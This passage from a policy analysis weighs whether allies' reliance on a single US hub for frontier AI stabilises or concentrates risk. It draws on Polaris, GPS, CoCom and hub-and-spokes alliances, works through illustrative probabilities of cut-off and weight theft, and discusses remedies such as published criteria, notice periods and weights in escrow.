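The wording of the agreements also mattered. Under the Polaris agreement, the United States "shall provide" missiles. Under a later amendment to the 1958 agreement, it only "may authorize" sales of submarine reactors, spare parts and fuel, on terms acceptable to itself. The Pax Silica declaration's promise to "endeavor" to provide access is weaker still.

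### Why France built its own force

France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, and the United States gave it little help. Kennedy explained why to Macmillan at Nassau. He thought helping France would increase pressure in West Germany for nuclear weapons, and that any other country that developed them would expect help too. He also saw that selling Polaris to Britain while refusing France would confirm President Charles de Gaulle's low opinion of American intentions.

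Kennedy then offered France Polaris on similar terms, and de Gaulle rejected the offer in January 1963. France had no submarines to carry the missiles and no warheads to fit them, and de Gaulle would not place French weapons in a force under foreign command. France put its first missile submarine into service in 1971, three years after Britain's first Polaris patrol. Even so, it bought American tanker aircraft to refuel its nuclear bombers, and Belfield points out that its aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* has an American-designed catapult.

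Britain's experience suggests that buying from an ally can work for decades. The United States has supplied Britain with missiles for more than 60 years, under presidents of both parties. But Britain was an unusually close ally, and the American government had refused France similar help before the Nassau agreement. A country deciding whether to trust a supplier in 2026 cannot assume it will be treated like Britain.

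Leicht argues for a $500 billion allied developer with reasoning close to de Gaulle's, but he questions his own premises. For example, he suggests that a country slightly behind the leaders might do well enough.

### Delivered missiles and hosted models

The United States could have stopped sending Britain spare parts for Polaris, but the sales agreement gave it no means of disabling a missile already on a British submarine. A supplier that hosts an AI model on its own computers can cut off all of an ally's access at once. The closest AI equivalent to a delivered Polaris missile is a copy of a model's weights on a government's own computers.

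Model weights become outdated much faster than missiles, though. Polaris served in the Royal Navy from 1968 to 1996, while Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after 84 days. If Britain had lost American support in 1975, it would still have had a dangerous weapon for years, whereas a government cut off by its frontier AI supplier would probably fall behind within months, even if it kept a copy of the model.

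Frontier AI also has many more customers than Polaris did. One navy used Polaris, and two governments managed the programme through officials who met about every three months. Thousands of banks, hospitals and software companies use frontier models under separate contracts with private firms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) makes the related point that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a nuclear weapon. An agreement modelled on Polaris might secure a defence ministry's access to one system, but it would not cover the country's other users.

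Key (2026) argues in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Trident tied Britain to American suppliers, whereas the June suspension raised the possibility that Britain could be locked out of some technologies entirely.

### GPS and the deliberate errors

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own use and also let civilians receive its signals for free. Until 2000, under a policy called Selective Availability, it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. American forces and approved allied forces used an encrypted signal without the added errors.

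The policy affected American sailors and surveyors as well as foreign ones, because they all received the same civilian signal. Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 affected Americans for a similar reason, since the company could not separate them from foreigners quickly enough. Users also got around the GPS errors with corrections broadcast from ground stations, which could measure the error because their locations were known. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships while the military was still degrading the signal.

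President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved to about 20 metres or better. The United States could still deny GPS to users in a particular region during a conflict. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would lack the Selective Availability feature. This was a stronger commitment than a change of policy, because a later president could not reintroduce the deliberate errors on satellites built without the feature. An AI supplier could make a comparable commitment by giving an ally a copy of a model's weights.

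### What Galileo cost and how long it took

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that friends and rivals of the United States alike paid for their own satellite systems because they might one day lose GPS. They put the total spent on Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and the revival of Russia's older GLONASS in the tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that when one state controls a vital service, even its friends build their own because they never fully believe that state's assurances.

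The dates only partly support this. European governments approved Galileo's development in March 2002, almost two years after Clinton had removed the errors, so poor civilian accuracy can no longer have been the main reason. One reason was that the United States could still deny the signal, but European governments also wanted jobs and a share of the satellite navigation market. It is hard to tell whether they would have paid for Galileo on security grounds alone.

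Washington at first objected to Galileo, partly because its planned signals would have overlapped with a new American military signal, so American forces jamming Galileo in a war could have jammed their own signal too. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004, and Europe changed its signal design. Europe got an independent system, but it had to negotiate with the United States over how that system would work.

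Galileo's planners had expected private investors to pay much of the cost and the service to begin in 2008. The private consortium collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the bill. Initial services began in December 2016, by which time the programme had cost roughly €10 billion. From approval to first service took 14 years and nine months, or about 5,390 days. If a company replaced its best model every 84 days, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, it would release about 64 models in that time:

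5,390 ÷ 84 ≈ 64

Galileo was still worth having in 2016 because people needed much the same thing from a navigation signal as they had in 2002. An allied AI developer would have to meet a standard that keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined country can therefore cheaply build a model that matches last year's, but its adversaries may already have a better one.

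Most new phones can use both Galileo and GPS, so when Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, their owners could still navigate by GPS. An ally with its own AI model could similarly use it alongside American ones, but its staff would have to keep their software working with both.

Britain helped pay for and build Galileo, a jointly owned satellite navigation system, as a member of the EU, but lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving. The founders of a jointly owned AI developer would need to decide in advance what a departing member could keep.

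GPS is also a poor guide to how easily a government could cut off one customer. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so its owner needs no account. American forces could jam GPS across an area, but they could not cut off a single Portuguese shipping company without affecting its neighbours. The supplier of a hosted AI model can cut off one customer by closing its account. GPS is also a government service, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to American law. Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes assurances about AI even less credible.

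### CoCom's vetoes and exceptions

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in 1949. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. Its officials met in Paris and kept lists of arms, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. No treaty bound the members. They agreed on the lists by consensus, and each government enforced them under its own law.

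A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc could ask for an exception. If a Polish university ordered a powerful computer from a French company, for example, France would send the details to the other members, who could ask about the machine's speed, its users and the safeguards against military use. If one member objected, France was supposed to refuse the sale. For less sensitive goods, governments could approve exports themselves and inform the others.

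The United States was CoCom's strongest member but could not always get its way. CoCom controlled trade with China more strictly than trade with the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra controls despite American opposition, and most other members followed. In 1982, without CoCom's agreement, President Reagan tried to stop European subsidiaries of American companies, and European companies using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

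The pipeline dispute resembles the attempt to apply American law to foreign users in June 2026, but European governments had more power in 1982. The factories were on their territory, so ministers could tell the managers to keep producing. In 2026, European ministers could not order Anthropic to switch Fable 5 back on, because it ran on computers in the United States.

### Where CoCom failed

Enforcement was uneven because it depended on each government's willingness to check its own exporters. The best-known failure came in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine described the machines as a simpler model to get a Japanese export licence. The sale became public in 1987, when the machines were already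 in use in a Soviet shipyard, and the US Congress imposed sanctions on the companies.

Stolen model weights would be as hard to recover as those machines. With hosted access, a supplier that discovers a buyer has lied can at least close the account, although it cannot take back the answers the buyer has already received.

CoCom also shows that allies can keep shared export restrictions after the original reason for them has gone. The committee closed in March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and members kept many of its restrictions until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 participating states, including former members of the Soviet bloc. They discuss common lists of controlled goods and technologies and share information, but each state decides its own exports and none can veto another's sale.

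CoCom's members could veto one another's sales but had no power to compel them. If France had belonged to an AI version of CoCom in June 2026, it could have objected to exports of Mythos 5 to China, but it would have had no right to obtain Mythos 5 for its own banks.

The United States accepted a common committee partly because other members made goods that the Soviet bloc wanted. An American ban on machine tools achieved little if Japan sold them. The same reasoning applies today to equipment for making advanced chips, much of which comes from the Netherlands and Japan. It is weaker for closed frontier models, because no other ally could sell China a close substitute for Mythos 5, so Washington needs allied votes less.

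CoCom's lists also changed slowly. Governments reviewed them over several years, and exporters complained that computers stayed on the lists long after newer machines had overtaken them. Woodward and Rogoyski identify a deeper difference, which is that CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, while the June 2026 order restricted access to a running service. A committee could leave a category of milling machine on a list for years, but to govern hosted models it would also have to decide who could keep using a service from day to day, and might have to decide again when the next model arrived three months later.

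## Whether one hub stabilises or concentrates risk

CoCom gave each member a say in what the others sold to the Soviet bloc, but no ally has had a comparable say in its own access to frontier AI. The table compares the main arrangements. It omits the G7's "trusted partners" scheme and the proposed joint developers because their terms are unsettled.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Published criteria | Notice | Appeal | What the ally keeps |
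|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | US Commerce Department | Limits, but not country assessments | Four months before companies had to comply | No procedure for changing tier | Installed chips |
| Company access lists | Anthropic or OpenAI, sometimes with US officials | Mostly, at Anthropic since October 2026 | None stated | Reapplying to the company | Flaws found and repairs made |
| Suspension of June 2026 | US commerce secretary | None | Under 90 minutes | None for foreign users | Its data, past answers and software |
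| British pre-release testing | White House and developers | None | None known | Lobbying | Skills, tests and past findings |
| Pax Silica | Each signatory | None | None | None | Its own factories and data centres |
| US-UAE partnership | Both governments, but Washington alone on licences | None known | None known | None known | Installed chips |
| Stored open-weight model | Nobody, for a copy already held | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | The model, if it has chips to run it |
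| Polaris | United States | Terms of supply | No procedure for ending supply | Talks between governments | Missiles, submarines and warheads |

Allies were safest when they physically held what they depended on, and published terms protected them less. The Diffusion Rule set out its terms in great detail, but the next administration abandoned it within four months. An ally that lost access to a hosted model could complain only to the company or government that had cut it off.

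### The case for a single hub

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. Every additional laboratory is another place to steal from. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), points out that a single project has less "surface area" to protect. If France, Japan and Canada each built a rival to Mythos 5, a spy could target whichever developer had the weakest security.

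A small number of producers is also easier to supervise. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced AI have only one to three suppliers, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Regulators could concentrate on five to ten large companies. A hub can also set uniform protection requirements, so that a buyer refused by one ally cannot go to a laxer one. CoCom lacked uniform enforcement, which helped Toshiba Machine sell its milling machines to the Soviet Union.

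So far allies have had little of this benefit. Rasser (2026) observes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models. The Diffusion Rule set a security standard for large data centres, but Washington never enforced it.

A single Western project might also reduce racing within the West. Forethought expects it to, because developers would no longer fear that a Western rival was about to overtake them. But a single hub can contain many projects. Anthropic and OpenAI, both under US jurisdiction, launched new models on the same day, 22 September 2026. The argument therefore supports Belfield's merged partnership more than the present arrangement, in which allies depend on the US government while US companies still race each other. A single hub does at least discourage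 allies from starting competing projects.

Allies may also be safer than they look because the hub needs them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes a long cut-off expensive. The United States also needs foreign chip factories, lithography machines and researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This dependence did not prevent the June suspension. It may have helped shorten it, although the public record shows negotiations with Anthropic and no concessions to allies.

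Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the suspension may have been a reasonable or a clumsy response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If that account is right, Washington was trying to contain a danger that also threatened its allies. The allies still had no say in whether the danger justified the suspension.

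### Why a hub may prefer separate deals

The term "hub and spokes" comes from American alliances in Asia. In the early 1950s the United States signed separate defence agreements with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas in Europe it had joined a common alliance, NATO. In *Powerplay*, Cha (2010) argues that the United States chose separate alliances in Asia to control its partners. It wanted to contain communism, but it also feared that fiercely anti-communist dictators would draw it into wars they started to strengthen their position at home. Cha uses "powerplay" for an unequal alliance designed to give the larger state as much control as possible over the smaller one's actions.

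This works because a small ally with one protector has no alternative. In a multilateral alliance, the smaller members can combine to restrain the largest. FPRI's *Doubling Down on Asia* (2018), a review of Cha's later book on the subject, quotes his view that "bilateral control is more effective and efficient" and that multilateralism would have "diluted" American influence. In an essay for the Rising Powers Initiative, Cha describes the result as a formal network with an informal hierarchy. Pax Silica fits this description because its signatories make the same promises to one another, but Washington alone decides which of them may use a restricted American model.

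Cha's reasoning also suggests how a hub could prevent a conflict. Suppose an allied government used Mythos 5 to attack a neighbour's power grid. The neighbour might retaliate against the United States, where the model runs. The US government could end the attack by closing the ally's account, which it could not do if the ally held the model's weights. A hub that fears reckless allies therefore has a reason to offer hosted access and to negotiate with each ally separately.

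Cha's theory explains the appeal of control better than it explains any particular decision. In 2026, American officials cited foreign military intelligence and Chinese buyers rather than the reason Cha describes, and nobody accused an ally of planning an attack. The agreement with the Emirates is closer to Cha's model, because Washington used access to chips to change an ally's conduct towards China.

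Izumikawa, a professor at Chuo University in Japan, disputes Cha's history in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System in East Asia* (2020). He finds that Washington wanted a multilateral alliance in Asia until the early 1960s, and that the Eisenhower administration kept working on one after the bilateral alliances were in place. In his account, the allies pursued close ties with the United States because American protection was worth far more than anything they could offer one another. Each ally that secured this protection then had less reason to cooperate with the others, an effect Izumikawa calls a "negative connection".

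Izumikawa's explanation fits several events of 2026. Britain lobbied for its own testers, the European Commission negotiated for ENISA, and the Emirates made their own agreement on chips. Britain, which had better early access than most allies, is not among the seven founders of the European laboratory announced in Paris, though its departure from the European Union is another likely reason. If he is right, Washington can keep its allies apart without trying to, by giving some of them good terms.

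### The case that a hub concentrates risk

The June suspension affected every allied country at once. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that existing continuity plans had not covered this. Those plans cover breakdowns that can be repaired, but a supplier cannot fix a withdrawal that the law requires.

Older Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, so a contract with a second American supplier still had some value. It may have less value for the newest models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

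A hub can also use access to make demands. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producer states to ask for security commitments, purchases or limits on Chinese technology in return for continued service. In June Washington made no public demand of allied governments, so the suspension is weak evidence of coercion, though it did show allies what a threat would look like. Ito (2026) argues in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* that the ability to switch between several frontier models deters coercion, because cutting off one of them would achieve little. Ito co-founded the Japanese company Sakana AI and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the argument holds if the alternatives are good enough and subject to different governments.

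Merging developers leaves attackers fewer targets but makes each one more valuable. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* warns that a single project might provoke larger and earlier attacks. If one site held the only frontier model, a thief could get the best model in existence, and a saboteur could deprive every ally of it. Forethought is very unsure whether merging would do more good than harm, and tentatively opposes it because it would give one project so much power.

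A mistake by the hub's government also affects every country that relies on the hub at once. According to CEPA, American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, yet the US government had it shut down within 24 hours of a company's complaint. If Fable 5 had been one of several leading models under different governments, another government could have examined the same evidence and kept its own model on sale.

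If there were several hubs and Washington restricted a dangerous model, another producer could keep selling an equivalent. The more permissive government would then set the level of risk for everyone. A single hub can restrict too much or too little, but it can at least cut off access to a dangerous model.

Allies may respond to a cut-off by switching suppliers or building their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." RUSI sees signs of this in a British plan for a sovereign frontier model, whose partners include BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, and in Singapore's use of the Chinese model Qwen for its national programme. Exit would also weaken the argument that a single hub reduces the risk of theft, because each new developer is another target. Restricting access to keep dangerous models in few hands could therefore leave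 more of them outside the hub's control.

Allies would be slow to leave a dominant supplier, though. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and Washington had dismantled most of the controls by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls on AI models may fail in the same way, but stress that an ally could spend months or years without the best models while that happened. The European Union even moved closer to Washington during the June suspension by joining Pax Silica.

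### A worked example

To see how these risks combine, suppose that in any year a firm has a 5% chance of failing, its government has a 5% chance of cutting off foreign users, and all these events are independent. The percentages are illustrative.

An ally with one supplier keeps its access only if neither event happens, so its chance of losing access is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%

An ally with two suppliers in the same country loses both if the government acts, or if the government does nothing and both firms fail:

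0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 5.2%

With suppliers in two different countries, the ally loses everything only if each supplier fails or is cut off separately:

0.0975 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.95%

Theft increases with the number of developers. If each developer has a 2% yearly chance of losing its weights to a thief, the chance of at least one theft among five developers is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

| The ally's suppliers | Loses all access in a year | Loses all access at least once in ten years | At least one supplier has its weights stolen in a year |
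|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.75% | 64% | 2% |
| Two in one country | 5.2% | 42% | 4% |
| Five in one country | 5.0% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Two in different countries | 0.95% | 9% | 4% |

An ally gains very little from a third, fourth or fifth American supplier, because the 5% chance that the US government cuts off access remains however many it has. Theft becomes more likely as the number of developers grows, but the risk of a cut-off depends mainly on how many governments control them. A hub with five competing developers therefore has most of the theft risk that supporters of a single hub want to avoid, and one government order could still cut off its allies. Merging the five would reduce the risk of theft to 2% but raise the allies' risk of losing all access to 9.75%.

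Buying from a developer that already exists in another country adds no new target for thieves. Creating a developer does. If allies built a sixth, in their own jurisdiction and with the same risks as the others, the yearly chance of a theft would rise from 9.6% to 11.4%, or by 1.8 percentage points. Their chance of losing all access would fall from 5.0% to about 0.5%, or by 4.5 points:

4.5 ÷ 1.8 = 2.5

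On these numbers, and before counting its cost, the new developer is worthwhile for the allies unless a theft would hurt them more than 2.5 times as much as losing all access. Washington already has access to American models, so it would gain little protection from the new developer but would share the risk of theft. The allies and Washington could therefore disagree about whether to build it even if they agreed on every probability.

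### What the calculation leaves out

The 5% chance of government action is a guess. The US government has cut off foreign users of frontier models once in the four years since OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That rate suggests a yearly risk above 5%, but a single case is poor evidence. The cut-off also lasted 18 days and covered two models, so a long, general one is probably much less likely.

The calculation also treats access as all or nothing. An ally that loses Mythos 5 may still have an older American model or a stored copy of Kimi K3, in which case it loses only the difference between Mythos 5 and the model it still has.

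Firms may also fail together if investors lose confidence in all of them or a shared supplier stops work. A war that stopped production at TSMC, for example, would hurt developers in more than one country.

Security probably varies between developers. A single well-protected laboratory might have less than a 2% chance of theft, but its greater value might attract more attempts. Its risk would have to rise nearly fivefold from 2% to match the combined risk of five ordinary developers.

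The most important assumption is that two governments' decisions are independent. Chinese developers, the main alternative to American ones, have relied partly on American chips. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation recalls a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. The November chip rule now restricts such arrangements.

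The effects have already reached China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, may not release its next flagship model until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all foreign computing power. Some data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to keep serving Chinese customers.

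Suppose that half of one government's cut-offs coincide with the loss of the other country's supply. Both supplies then fail together in 2.5% of years, and the chance of losing everything is:

0.025 + (0.05 × 0.05) + (0.925 × 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 3.0%

That is about three times the original 0.95%, but still well below the 5.2% for two suppliers in one country, so a second jurisdiction is useful even if it is only partly independent. It would become more independent if Chinese developers could train leading models on Huawei's chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether they can.

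For hosted models, the cases suggest that a single hub concentrates risk more than it stabilises. Allies have already lost access at the same time, while the supposed benefits of a hub, a common security standard and less racing, remain mostly hypothetical. The argument for a hub is stronger for model weights, because a theft cannot be undone, while a suspension of access can. None of the cases involves the theft of a frontier model's weights, so they cannot show whether American control has prevented one.

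### Published criteria

Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek assurances like those governments use for energy and defence supplies, starting with published criteria for any restriction. Allied governments had no such assurances in June. Just Security, a legal website, noted that the US government had not published its order, reasons or legal basis. Bloomberg made the order public four days later by printing the letter, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

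Besides helping allies plan, criteria could tie each problem to a proportionate response, which Rasser says the United States lacks. For a weakness like the one in Fable 5, the government might require a new filter within a week and suspend the model only if the developer failed to provide one.

Criteria published in a regulation would bind a hub only loosely. Officials would have to amend the regulation or openly depart from it, and a developer could cite it in its defence. But the Commerce Department could still act by is-informed letter, an informal tool that the department is using more often, according to HSF Kramer. Congress could forbid the use of these letters against allied customers. Such a law would be much harder to reverse than a department's policy, though a later Congress could repeal it.

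### Notice

A rule requiring 90 days' notice would need an exception for emergencies, and the hub would decide what counts as an emergency. The officials who described their June order as a last resort would almost certainly have used the exception.

Advance notice would help most with slower decisions, such as withdrawing approval from a country over a trade dispute. An ally could also ask to be consulted during an emergency, so that its own security agency would see the evidence within a few days. Consultation would not restore the service, but it might expose a mistake sooner.

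Woodward and Rogoyski advise customers to put notice periods in their contracts where they can. These bind the supplier but not its government. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised European customers to go to court if any government orders it to suspend service. A lawsuit would protect customers only if the company was willing to fight its own government and a judge put the order on hold in time. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, even though it disagreed with it.

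### Standing exemptions for allied defenders

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers should preserve access for allied cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders even when they have to cut off other users. These three groups have the strongest claim to access because, if cut off, they would still face attackers who keep their own tools.

The idea has some support in Congress. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan wants priority access for Australia and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports her view that the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from these partners. An exemption for the Five Eyes would still leave out Japan, Germany and most of NATO.

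A standing exemption with a list of approved defenders would also have let Anthropic keep serving them in June while it worked out which of its other customers were foreign. The new tiers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program could supply much of that list.

The commerce secretary could still cancel an exemption, as Lutnick reserved the right to do with his June list. An exemption would be harder to cancel if Congress wrote it into law, or if allied and American defenders worked so closely together that a cut-off would damage American networks too. British testers already worked that closely with their American counterparts, but the White House still asked developers to bypass them.

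### Weights in escrow

In escrow, a neutral party holds something valuable and hands it over when an agreed event occurs. A developer could deposit encrypted weights with a custodian in an allied country, who would release them if the hub cut off access for more than, say, 30 days without showing evidence of misuse. None of the arrangements in the table includes such a deposit. Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to store open-weight models locally comes closest, but an ally that followed it would have a weaker model.

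Escrow could preserve access after the United States decided to withdraw it, if the custodian held both the weights and the key outside American jurisdiction. Washington could not switch off that copy, though it could threaten the custodian with sanctions or the developer with penalties. If an American official or company held the key, the escrow would be no safer than hosted access.

The protection would fade quickly, because Anthropic replaced each of its early Mythos models within three months. Anthropic would have to deposit every new version to keep the protection current, and the Commerce Department could stop the next deposit with a letter. As with an open-weight model, the ally would need chips and staff to run the deposited model. A model deposited in June would probably be useful for the rest of the year and outdated after that.

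Escrow also brings back the problem of theft, because the weights could be stolen from the custodian too. If a custodian were as likely to be robbed as a developer, one deposit would add about as much risk as a sixth developer. Splitting the key among several parties would help, but after a release the ally would have to protect the weights to the same standard as the developer. A developer would be reluctant to hand over its most valuable asset, and the hub would have good security reasons to forbid it.

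Allies might get part of the same protection by hosting the developers' data centres. Head Topics reports that Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location for training models. A data centre there would give Australian ministers and courts some authority over the hardware, as European governments had over their factories in the pipeline dispute of 1982. But Anthropic would still control the software and answer to the US government, so the Australian government would need to secure a legal right to a working copy of the software before any dispute began.
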